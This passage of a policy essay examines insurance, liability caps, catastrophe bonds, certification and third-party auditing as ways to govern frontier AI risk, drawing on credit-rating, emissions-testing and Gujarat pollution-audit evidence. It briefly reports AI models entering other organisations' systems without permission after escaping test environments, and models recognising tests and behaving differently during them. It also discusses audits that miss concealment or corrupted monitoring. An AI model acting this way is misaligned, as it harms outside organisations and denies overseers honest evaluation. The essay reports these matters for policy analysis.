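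The industry pool is the weakest part of the comparison with nuclear power. About 95 reactors share the cost of the nuclear pool. If five frontier developers had to raise $20 billion after an accident, each would owe $4 billion, about 24 times the charge for one reactor. They would also owe it just as customers and investors were leaving the industry. An electricity company can usually keep selling power from its other plants, but a developer might have to withdraw the model that earned most of its revenue.

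Somebody must also decide when a catastrophe has happened. CSIS points out that reactors stand in known places under one regulator, while thousands of businesses may build the same AI model into their products. It wants the law to define which model failures qualify, how large the total loss must be to activate the backstop, and which official certifies the event. Disputes over vague wording can take years to resolve. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and settled only in January 2024.

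Waiting for data before setting terms makes sense for common failures, but for catastrophes enough data might never arrive. A database of reports could soon show how often medical chatbots invent billing codes, though it would reveal almost nothing about the chance that a model helps someone release a pathogen. Reports of near misses would be more useful, if developers recognised and reported them.

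### Bonds that pay when disaster strikes

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors outside the insurance industry. An insurer that wants $200 million of hurricane protection sells bonds for that amount and puts the money in a separate account. Investors receive interest and a share of the insurer's premiums. If no qualifying hurricane occurs before the bond expires, they get their $200 million back. If one does, the insurer keeps the money. Because the money is already in the account, the insurer can collect it even if the investors go bankrupt. Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses such bonds for earthquakes.

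Many of these bonds pay when a measurable event occurs, such as wind above a certain speed, so nobody has to wait for claims. Leung and colleagues say that AI has no accepted measure of this kind. A bond that paid when a model went offline might pay for a harmless one-day outage but not for a year of subtly dangerous advice from a model that stayed online. This mismatch between the measured event and the actual loss is called basis risk.

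The $320 million of pandemic bonds that the World Bank sold in 2017 carried serious basis risk. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people but did not qualify for a payment, because the terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The bonds paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but only in spring 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

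Another disadvantage of AI bonds is that investors would demand a higher return. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because a hurricane in Florida rarely brings down the stock market. A disaster at a leading AI developer might well do so, and investors would then lose money on the bond and on their shares at the same time. The catastrophe bond market is also small for this purpose, with investors holding somewhat more than $50 billion of bonds of all kinds in 2025.

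### Who pays for the promise

A liability cap moves losses above the cap from the company to its victims, and a free government guarantee moves them to taxpayers. Critics call both subsidies, and in principle they are right. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody knows. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the Price-Anderson Act subsidized each reactor by about $22 million per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008.

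Trout, who wants a cap on AI liability, replies that every company already has one, because it cannot pay more than it owns. He argues that a legal cap set well above that level, combined with compulsory insurance, would leave victims with more money than they can expect now. He would also make liability exclusive, as nuclear law does, so that victims could claim only against the developer. Insurers would then not have to set money aside for the same accident at several companies.

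This is a good defence for small developers. A cap at Trout's figure of $200 billion would give nothing to a company worth $50 billion, but it would protect a company worth $400 billion from half of what it could lose. The subsidy would therefore go to the richest developers.

The terms of a backstop can affect how careful people are. Pool Re pays the British Treasury for its guarantee. American insurers pay nothing in advance for their terrorism backstop, although the US Treasury must recover money through surcharges on policyholders after all but the largest attacks. According to CSIS, the GovAI report describes the American scheme as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence that it has made people less careful. Trout is more critical of national compensation funds that charge every company the same rate, such as the American oil spill fund with its fixed tax per barrel. He thinks they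 weaken the incentive to take care more than any other form of insurance, because being careful doesn't reduce what a company pays.

CSIS's backstop could change developers' behaviour even if the catastrophe never came. CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing in that case, which is true of the cash, but a developer with a free guarantee could raise money more cheaply and take more risk long before anyone made a claim.

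The best argument for a backstop is that governments usually pay anyway. Congress rescued airlines after September 2001 and small businesses in 2020, though the companies had paid no premiums for that help and passed no inspections. A backstop arranged in advance could at least require both. Tran questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good. That objection is strongest against a free guarantee. If developers paid a fee that rose with the danger of their models, the arrangement would resemble a tax on risk, though a government that kept the fee low to help its industry would still be subsidizing it.

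### When nobody is left to claim

No layer of insurance can compensate victims if the disaster kills them and everyone who might have paid them. Insurers would never have to pay claims for human extinction, so they have no financial reason to include that risk in their premiums.

Insurance could still matter before such an event. Suppose the law required developers to have cover before training a frontier model. The requirement would have to apply that early because a model might cause harm inside the company before any customer used it. An insurer could then demand to see a developer's safeguards and refuse cover if it found them inadequate, so its approval would in effect be a licence. But an insurer that stands to lose only $2 billion might approve a model that a government would stop. And if the state forced a joint underwriting association to cover every developer, as Trout's plan allows,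 insurers would largely lose the power to refuse. Trout would probably accept that, because he does not want a shortage of cover to halt AI development.

The state could also charge for losses that private insurers don't account for. Trout imagines a government insurer of last resort whose premiums would work like a tax on the risk, perhaps set using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. He admits that such markets need much more work. Extinction is particularly difficult for them because nobody could collect on a winning bet that it would happen.

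Setting such a premium requires a numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Like Weil's punitive awards, the premium would rise tenfold if that estimate did. An official deciding whether to permit a model also has to judge the danger, but needs to know only whether it is too high.

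## Voluntary standards, certificates and audits

An insurer cannot reward a developer's safeguards until somebody has examined them. A developer can also pay for an examination that no insurer or law requires, as firms in many other industries do. If the developer passes, the examiner issues a certificate stating that the developer or its product meets a written standard.

### Why a firm would buy a mark

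Suppose half the AI systems on sale to hospitals are safe and worth $100,000 to a buyer, while the other half are unsafe and worth $60,000. Hospitals that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $80,000. A company that spends $90,000 to make each safe system loses money on every sale, so it spends less on safety or leaves the market. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example.

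Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, see the same problem in AI. They cite a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% of whom thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. A careful developer could publish its system's faults to prove its honesty, but plaintiffs and competitors could use the list against it, and a rival that published nothing would avoid that risk.

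Suppose that a certificate lets a company earn an extra $5 million from hospitals. A careful company would spend $2 million on the audit, while a careless one would spend $8 million because it would have to fix its product first, so only careful companies apply. If auditors became lenient and the careless company could pass for $4 million without fixing anything important, both kinds would apply and hospitals could no longer use the certificate to tell them apart.

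A careless company can also cheat. Suppose it spends $2 million on the audit and hides its faults. If nobody finds out, it earns the extra $5 million. If somebody does, it earns nothing extra and loses $10 million of other business. With p as the chance of exposure, its expected gain in millions of dollars is

5 × (1 − p) − 10 × p − 2 = 3 − 15p

Cheating pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%.

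Hospitals will pay for a certification mark because they are responsible for what happens to their patients. Few customers have a similar reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons. If such a safeguard cost a developer $10 million, prevented $50 million of expected harm to strangers and brought in only $1 million of extra business, the developer would not pay to install it and have it certified.

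Governments are an exception, since they buy AI and are also responsible for public safety. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want governments to write audits into their purchasing rules. They also argue that developers share a reputation. The accident at Three Mile Island set back the whole nuclear industry, and China's 2008 milk scandal spread distrust across food companies for years. A shared reputation gives developers a reason to support audits, but mostly audits of their least careful rivals, who are the least willing to pay for them.

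### What three marks measure

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company that sells software for screening job applicants would first choose which products and offices the certificate will cover. It would then write a policy, assign responsibilities and assess how its software could harm people. The standard lists 38 controls, and the company must record which ones it uses and justify leaving out the rest.

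After the company has audited itself, an outside certification body reads its documents and then visits. If the company's policy requires a manager to approve each new software version, the auditor might ask for the last five approvals. If one is missing, the company has to correct the fault before it gets its certificate, which normally lasts three years. Auditors return every year for a shorter surveillance audit, which checks a sample of the system. The company needs a full reassessment to renew its certificate.

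Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the audit firm Schellman in January 2025. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The certificate may still have been right, because an auditor can confirm that a company assesses risks and reviews incidents without learning what its next model will do.

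AIUC-1, the standard of the insurer that employs Trout, covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. It combines document review with technical tests, such as attempts to trick an agent into revealing private data. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says testers repeat the tests every quarter and that customers can now combine the certificate with SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects data. The tests are more informative than a policy document, but they apply to one product. If a customer service agent passes, a buyer still knows little about what the underlying model could do in a product with fewer restrictions.

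Underwriters Laboratories has tested goods since 1894, when fire insurers paid its founder to examine electrical equipment. Its engineers might overheat a sample toaster and pull on its cord. Inspectors later visit the factory unannounced to check that new toasters match the sample. Brundage and colleagues, who include employees of UL Solutions and AIUC, cite the laboratory as evidence that firms will pay for certification when customers avoid uncertified goods. But American electrical codes and workplace rules require approved equipment in many places, so the law creates part of the demand.

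| Mark | What the examiner checks | Follow-up | What it would show about a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, records and staff | Yearly audit | Its developer has an organised way of managing risk |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its safeguards | Quarterly tests | One product built on it resisted the attacks that testers tried |
| Underwriters Laboratories' product mark | Samples of a product | Factory inspections | The tested version met a fixed limit, if experts could agree on one |

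Testing works for toasters because they have few hazards and every unit of a design is the same. An AI developer, however, can change a model's filters or connect it to new tools the day after a test. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) concludes that auditing a model gives the most direct view of its dangerous abilities, while auditing the surrounding systems and management gives broader and more durable coverage. A developer that wanted to reassure the public would therefore need both kinds of audit.

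### Do certificates improve conduct?

Certified firms may be safer because they had to improve to pass, or because firms that were already safe could pass at little cost. Either way, the certificate helps a hospital choose a safer supplier, but the public gains little if firms behave as they did before.

ISO 9001 is a general standard for managing quality, which firms adopt largely to please customers. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) studied it in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted it were much more likely to survive than similar companies that did not, and their sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

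Studies of ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management, are more relevant to AI because pollution mostly harms people outside the company. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major polluters. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others did, even after the researchers controlled for past performance and for facilities choosing whether to join.

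Allen Blackman (2012) studied more than 80,000 Mexican facilities and found a less encouraging result. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to become certified, so the certificate attracted some of the worse performers. He then compared certified plants with similar uncertified ones and found no statistically significant difference in later fines. This does not rule out a small benefit, but he concluded that certification had no large, lasting effect on whether plants obeyed the law.

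The American facilities faced inspections and emissions rules with or without a certificate, so their improvement does not show that certification works without a regulator. All three studies also measure common events, which makes them a poor guide to rare disasters, as the Ostroms' police surveys are.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. According to Mascellino, they made four commitments:

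- Internal controls will monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these groups and make sure that the company acts on them.

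The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement says only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

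Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may start a month before the companies must have even minimum standards to audit against.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement. Basu (2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company that lied publicly about having an audit might still face a deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. But Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

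In early December, the companies had apparently not announced whom they would hire or what the auditors could see. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, points out that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Stricter qualifications would probably help her firm win business, but she is right about the gap. Two developers could keep the same promise with very different assessments. A developer could hire a firm to test one product for three weeks and plausibly say that it had complied.

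*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. Developers write their own frameworks, so a company that promises little could pass the audit more easily than one that promises more.

### What outsiders can verify

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, according to how much an auditor sees and how much it must take on trust.

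| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months; queries to one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; some view of the model's workings, plus internal records and interviews | Negligence, selective reporting and gaps between policy and practice | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
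| 3 | Years; full access and authority to examine any concern | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they considered the first level the best anyone had achieved and thought the second would be feasible by mid-year. The third looked very difficult and the fourth infeasible. Cost is not the main obstacle for the leading developers. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement would cover 1,500 second-level audits at the minimum price.

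Access is a bigger problem. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. Some struggled with low limits on the number of questions, and developers sometimes changed the model during a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reported in September that most outside evaluators had still not seen developers' live internal systems.

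A voluntary checklist called AEF-1 sets basic conditions for an evaluator's independence and access. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the checklist covers access to the AI system, data and documents, but does not require access to the underlying code, the development process or the people who built the system.

Outside testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, since a more skilled tester might have found it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies suggesting that testing only a model's answers misses risks, and adds that experts have little consensus on how to conduct outside evaluations or what to do with the results. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the most capable models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them, so a test that finds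 no danger may be least reliable for the models that cause the most concern.

An accurate audit finding can also mislead. An auditor may correctly report that a public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks while the developer's own staff use a version without the filters. Or the filters may work until a thief copies the model and runs it without them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its computers and how its managers decide to release a model.

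Continuous monitoring would help with changes after release, but it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. The basic technology for fifteen of them is already used commercially, but Ansari found it reliable only if the company running the model cooperated and its users had limited skill. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

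Even with limited access, government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But those developers had agreed to the tests. A developer that wants to hide a problem can refuse a voluntary audit or choose one that doesn't cover it.

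## Certifiers paid by the firms they judge

A developer that agrees to an audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. The six companies in the White House accord will do so, as do most firms that buy certificates in other industries. Economists call this issuer-pays, because companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. An auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to give it the good result it wants.

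Defenders of the arrangement rely on reputation, because firms will stop paying for a certificate that buyers have learned to ignore.

### The price of being strict

A certifier might have three clients, each worth $2 million a year, that would leave if it applied its standard strictly. Leniency keeps that $6 million but risks a scandal that would cost the certifier $100 million in lost business. If the chance of exposure is 2% a year, the expected cost is $2 million a year, so the certifier can expect to be $4 million a year better off if it is lenient.

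| Yearly chance of exposure | Business kept by leniency | Expected cost of scandal | Net gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 million | $10 million | −$4 million |
| 2% | $6 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| 0.1% | $6 million | $0.1 million | $5.9 million |

A certifier gains from being strict only when the chance of exposure is above 6%. Customers would soon expose a certifier that passed faulty bathroom scales, because they can weigh themselves elsewhere. But reputation gives the least protection against the rarest failures. If a fault shows only in a catastrophe with a 0.1% yearly chance, the certifier's reputation would have to be worth $6 billion to keep it strict.

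Some auditors will stay strict anyway out of professional pride, and a small lapse may come to light before a large one. But a reputation is worth only the future profits it brings in. If new competitors halved those profits, the certifier would have $50 million to lose, and strictness would pay only if the chance of exposure were above 12%.

### Shopping among honest raters

Ratings can be too high even if every rater is honest. Say a bond is worth $100, and each agency's estimate is equally likely to be $90 or $110. A company that asks one agency and publishes its estimate will report $100 on average. If it asks two agencies and publishes only the higher estimate, it will report $110 unless both estimates are $90, which makes the average $105. With three agencies, the average is $107.50.

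The effect depends on how much honest raters disagree. For a simpler bond that agencies value at either $99 or $101, asking two of them adds only 50 cents. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings became inflated when they did, before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but shopping for ratings became worthwhile only once the assets were complicated enough for raters to disagree. AI auditors would probably disagree a lot. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and the uncertainty in test results often goes unreported.

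*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) allows the raters to be dishonest as well. In its model, an agency gets private information about whether an investment is good or bad and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors recognize inflated ratings, but others, such as a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on the results, trust them. An agency loses some of its reputation if an investment it rated highly defaults.

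In this model, investors are often worse off with two agencies than with one, because the issuer's chance to shop for a favorable rating outweighs the value of a second opinion. Agencies inflate ratings most in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose the agencies. They treat large and repeat clients most generously. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) uses a different model and also finds that competing agencies inflate ratings more than a monopolist does.

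The result about large clients is a bad sign for AI auditing, because there are only about five frontier developers and an auditor that offends one may lose a fifth of its possible market.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Until the early 1970s, investors paid for credit ratings. Cheap photocopying then made it easy to share a rating without paying, and the agencies began to charge issuers. Regulators also wrote ratings into their rules. Many pension funds can buy only bonds with good ratings, and insurers must hold more capital against bonds with bad ones, so issuers need good ratings even if no investor believes them.

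In the 2000s, credit rating agencies earned a growing share of their income from bonds backed by bundles of mortgages and other loans. A few banks arranged most of these deals. Bolton and his co-authors cite a Securities and Exchange Commission sample of subprime mortgage deals in which twelve firms accounted for 80% of the business. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. In April 2007, an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". From that year on, the agencies downgraded many of these bonds, including large numbers they had rated AAA, the top grade.

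The agencies blamed honest error. Deven Sharma, the president of Standard & Poor's, told Congress that the firm's historical data and assumptions had led it to greatly underestimate how bad things could get. That was surely part of it, but John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that agencies often adjusted the results of their own models, usually upwards. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites another comparison by Griffin and Tang, from inside a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these products more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades, so the agency apparently had better information than it used in the ratings it sold.

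A libertarian can fairly reply that this was hardly a free market. The Securities and Exchange Commission created an official category of rating agency in 1975, mergers reduced it to three firms, and for years the commission admitted no new ones. Rules that required ratings also guaranteed demand for them, however poor they were. Any law that requires AI audits regardless of their quality could likewise guarantee demand for poor ones.

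### What happened when Fitch grew

If weak competition was the problem, more competition should have improved ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Fitch, a much smaller rival, expanded through mergers. Its share of ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to test how competition affected the two larger agencies.

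Where Fitch gained more of the market, the older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to bond prices, and became worse at predicting default. In one comparison, where Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

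Becker and Milbourn think this happened because competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. They add that feedback is slow in this market, since agencies often rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures. Shopping for favorable ratings does not explain it well, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays.

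Some other feature of an industry might have both attracted Fitch and made the industry's ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn checked for this and found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to how much an industry borrowed or earned. Company accounts also predicted default as well as before, so the companies had not become harder to judge. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence on government ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that the two older agencies' ratings between 2000 and 2016 were higher after Fitch gained market share and lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained it. It is therefore plausible, but not settled, that competition corrupted credit ratings.

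### Passing dirty cars in New York

Vehicle emissions testing provides cleaner evidence, because the car owner wants a pass while other people breathe the fumes. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 American states that let competing private firms test cars' emissions and 11 that run the tests themselves. New York uses private firms, mostly garages and car dealers. The state sets the price of a test, so garages cannot compete on price. During the period of the study below, a test was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere.

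Garages earn more from repairs than from testing. The owner of a typical large car might spend more than $2,000 a year on service and repairs, about half of which is gross profit for the garage. Owners whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return the next year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. It compared facilities that had many rivals within a fifth of a mile with those that had few, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival raised the chance of a pass by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival led a facility to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

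Several details suggest that competition for customers was the cause. Companies and city governments that tested only their own vehicles did not become more lenient when other testing facilities were nearby. The effect was larger for older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate. Facilities in their first year of business became more lenient under competition than established ones did, presumably because they had few customers and little reputation to lose.

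All of this happened under public supervision. In 2010 the state audited every facility at least once, for a total of nearly 7,000 audits, and it suspended 109 licences and revoked another 66. A garage also has to cheat to pass a dirty car, for example by testing a clean car in its place. An AI auditor could be lenient without lying, by choosing easier tests or asking fewer questions, and this would be much harder for a supervisor to prove.

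### When a new rater is stricter

Competition between certifiers can raise standards. A.M. Best was once the only agency that rated American insurers, and it gave strong and middling companies the same grade. Standard & Poor's then entered the market with stricter requirements. *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2011) found that Standard & Poor's attracted insurers that were better than the average for their grade. These companies wanted a hard test because passing it set them apart from weaker rivals. Ratings became more informative, at least by the standard of the paper's model.

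A private rater can be stricter than the government. In *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, Basten and Kartasheva (2025) found that A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than American regulators' capital rules did, and that its ratings led some insurers to manage the risk better. This is the best evidence in this field for private governance, because it concerns rare and very large losses. But insurers have long records of hurricanes, and an insurer with a poor rating loses customers who worry that it couldn't pay their claims.

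Who pays the certifier also matters. Günter Strobl and Han Xia, whose work Duflo and her co-authors cite, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings widened when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from investors, seem to become more accurate under competition, and their forecasts are tested within months.

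| Market | Who pays | What the payer wants | When errors show | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | The issuer | A high rating | After years | Higher, less accurate ratings, though disputed |
| Emissions tests | The car owner | A pass | Rarely | More passes |
| Insurers' ratings | The insurer | To stand out from weaker rivals | When an insurer gets into trouble | Stricter ratings |
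| Stock analysis | Investors, indirectly | A good forecast | Within months | Better forecasts |

Competition among certifiers raises standards when the firm paying for an audit gains from an accurate result. A company selling AI to hospitals might therefore seek out a strict auditor of its product's reliability. It might not do the same for its safeguards against misuse by terrorists, because hospitals have little reason to pay for those safeguards.

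The closest AI equivalent of an investor-paid rating would be an audit that an insurer commissions before selling coverage. The insurer would want accurate findings, but mainly about accidents whose losses fall within its policy limit.

### The Gujarat experiment

Government inspections had failed to control industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, so in 1996 the state's High Court required many of the dirtier plants to hire private auditors. An audit team visits a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution board.

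The court anticipated conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could ban firms that filed false reports. But plants still chose and paid their auditors. The fee averaged about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably making up readings.

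Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants to stay under the old rules. For the others they changed four things over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
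- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the engineers repeated readings at plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants emitted more soot and dust than the law allowed, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading would attract little attention, while the engineers found 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

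Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Even under the new system, auditors reported too many readings just below the limit.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% fall. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

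The pollution board's enforcement explains this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Honest reports changed behaviour only where plants expected somebody to act on them, which is discouraging for an AI accord without penalties.

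The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and the engineers checking them to start colluding. Duflo and her co-authors tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

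In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose the match. 3ie, which funds studies of development programmes, attributes the adoption partly to local conditions. Courts already supervised pollution control, citizens were active, and even the plants and auditors agreed that the old audits did not work. AI developers do not yet have a comparable record of failed audits to agree on.

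### An AI clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a plan much like Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and decide which auditor examines each developer. Gujarat's auditors had certificates and rules of conduct from the start, so accreditation would probably achieve little unless the clearinghouse also controlled the fees and assignments.

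The federation turned to private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A president could also pressure the clearinghouse, but an official who assigns auditors by lottery has less power to favour a company than one who decides whether its model is safe.

Under central assignment, the three clients of the certifier in the earlier example could no longer leave, so leniency would not save it $6 million. But it would still skip the hardest tests if that saved $500,000 and the expected cost of a scandal was only $100,000. A one-in-five chance of a re-audit, with a $5 million penalty for skipped tests, would add $1 million to the expected cost of skipping them, so running the tests would be cheaper. Duflo and her co-authors likewise argue that the parts of their reform depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor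 could accept a higher fee without doing better work.

### Who fills the pool

Pooled fees work best when no client pays a large share of them. If five developers split the cost of the clearinghouse equally, any one of them could threaten to leave and take a fifth of the budget with it. The plants in Gujarat didn't have this leverage because the researchers raised the money themselves. Voluntary membership also lets the developers with the most to hide stay out. Illinois already requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, and a similar law could require them to pay the clearinghouse and accept the auditor it assigns.

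The Council on Foreign Relations is more worried about who pays for the standards. It wants only funders outside the industry to pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while developers would pay for shared testing tools. This division is sensible because randomly assigning auditors cannot correct a weak standard that they all have to use.

### Drawing lots among very few auditors

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all measured the same pollutants in the same way. For AI, the council considers people who can test frontier models the scarcest resource, and most of them now work in the private sector. If only three firms were qualified, a developer would draw the same auditor every third year on average. A strict auditor could also lose other work, since developers buy advice and extra tests outside any compulsory audit. Its staff might also hope for jobs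 at the companies they examine. The clearinghouse could ban this outside work and delay these job moves, but some of the few qualified people would then choose not to become auditors.

An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and her co-authors suggest assignments of more than a year where learning a client's affairs is costly, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would let an AI auditor see more, but would also give it more time to grow friendly with the developer.

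Having few auditors helps in one way while developers still choose their own, because a developer cannot easily replace a strict one. This may not last, because new audit requirements will attract new firms, and in New York the newcomers were the most lenient.

### Making auditors pay

Courts could make certifiers liable for bad certificates. White recounts in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* that the American government sued Standard & Poor's for fraud in February 2013 over its ratings of mortgage bonds between 2004 and 2007. The agency settled two years later for $1.375 billion. A penalty of that size should worry any rating agency, but it came long after the bonds had failed.

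Liability would deter a small AI auditor much less than the developer it audits, because damages would exceed the auditor's assets far sooner. An auditor with $50 million in assets and a 0.1% yearly chance of approving a model that causes a catastrophe would expect to lose only $50,000 a year, however large the damage. Unlimited liability might also persuade cautious firms to leave the business to reckless ones. A fine for reporting tests that the auditor never ran would be more useful, because the government could impose it without waiting for a disaster and the auditor could afford to pay it.

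### Checking the checkers

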